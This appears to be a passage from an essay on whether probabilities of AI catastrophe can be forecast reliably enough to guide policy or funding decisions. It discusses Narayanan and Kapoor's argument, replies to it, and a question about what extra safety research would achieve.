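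Extending a measured trend therefore did at least as well as experts in both the energy comparison and the tournament. Nobody can do this for the doubling question, because there are no past measurements of the risk. The forum commenter's assumption that each doubling of effort removes a fixed share of the risk looks very much like Wright's law, but the commenter had to make up the percentage, which users of Wright's law estimate from cost records.

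More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. None of the 2030 questions that the institute describes is about what additional safety research would achieve.

### The argument that such probabilities are too unreliable

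In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. They say a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to use a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might change by 20% if the insurer chose a different set of drivers, but it would still be accurate enough to run a business. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent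 AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can also use theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable theory exists for either.

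Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use an example to show why this fails for small risks. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with another common scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

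This conclusion is too strong, because the numbers apply only when F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. An organiser could find 800 such questions about accidents, diseases and weather, much as the Forecasting Research Institute has done in its experiment on low probabilities. The harder problem is that someone who is accurate about lightning deaths may have no idea what a safety researcher achieves. More questions about lightning won't solve this, because the reference class for safety research is still missing.

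Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons why estimates might be too high. Under the second scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates a rare event is penalized very little. An unsure forecaster used to such rules may therefore choose a number near the top of the plausible range. The effect on estimates of the relative reduction is less clear, since nobody has scored forecasts of it.

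### The reply that every decision implies a number

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger says that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but few say how large they think it is. Publishing what experts and accurate forecasters believe gives people something definite to disagree with, even if both groups are wrong. Karger compares this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded economists' expectations about growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison makes AI forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because economists' errors can be measured regularly against official statistics.

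The reply is correct, but a decision usually implies a limit rather than an exact number. At the prices used earlier, a researcher-year has to avert 0.1 microdooms to be worth paying for. A funder who pays is acting as if the effect is at least that large, and one who refuses is acting as if it is smaller, even if they call the question unanswerable. This doesn't show that a panel's estimate would be better than the funder's own hunch, and Karger accepts that there is less evidence for the usefulness of subjective forecasts than for that of, say, weather forecasts. He also thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation of how people arrived at it. It may help to ask panel members whether a researcher-year averts more or less than 0.1 microdooms, and why, since people who disagree tenfold about the exact figure can still agree on that.

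Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mainly about governments. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people, for example by limiting the release of AI models. They don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts, which would include a foundation or a graduate choosing a career. A foundation can hire a researcher without the public's agreement, but it still needs evidence, and the missing reference class is as much of a problem for its estimate as for a government's.

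Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A foundation could follow this advice by preferring safety work with other benefits, such as finding security flaws in systems that people already use. The advice is less helpful for judging research that matters only if AI becomes capable of taking over, or for choosing between any safety research and malaria nets. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high, and that if the uncertainty is so great, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

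Another reader pointed out that a probability of catastrophe alone doesn't show policymakers what a measure would change, which they need to know. With an asteroid, one can compare the risk if nobody acts with the risk if someone tries to divert it. With AI there is no clear case in which nobody acts, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. The reader thought this made the probabilities useless. The doubling question avoids the problem because both scenarios it compares include the safety work that companies would do anyway.

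It also avoids part of the reference class problem, since a panel can use the records of other fields to help estimate how much more research a doubling would produce. The panel would still have to rely on judgment to estimate how much that research lowers the risk.
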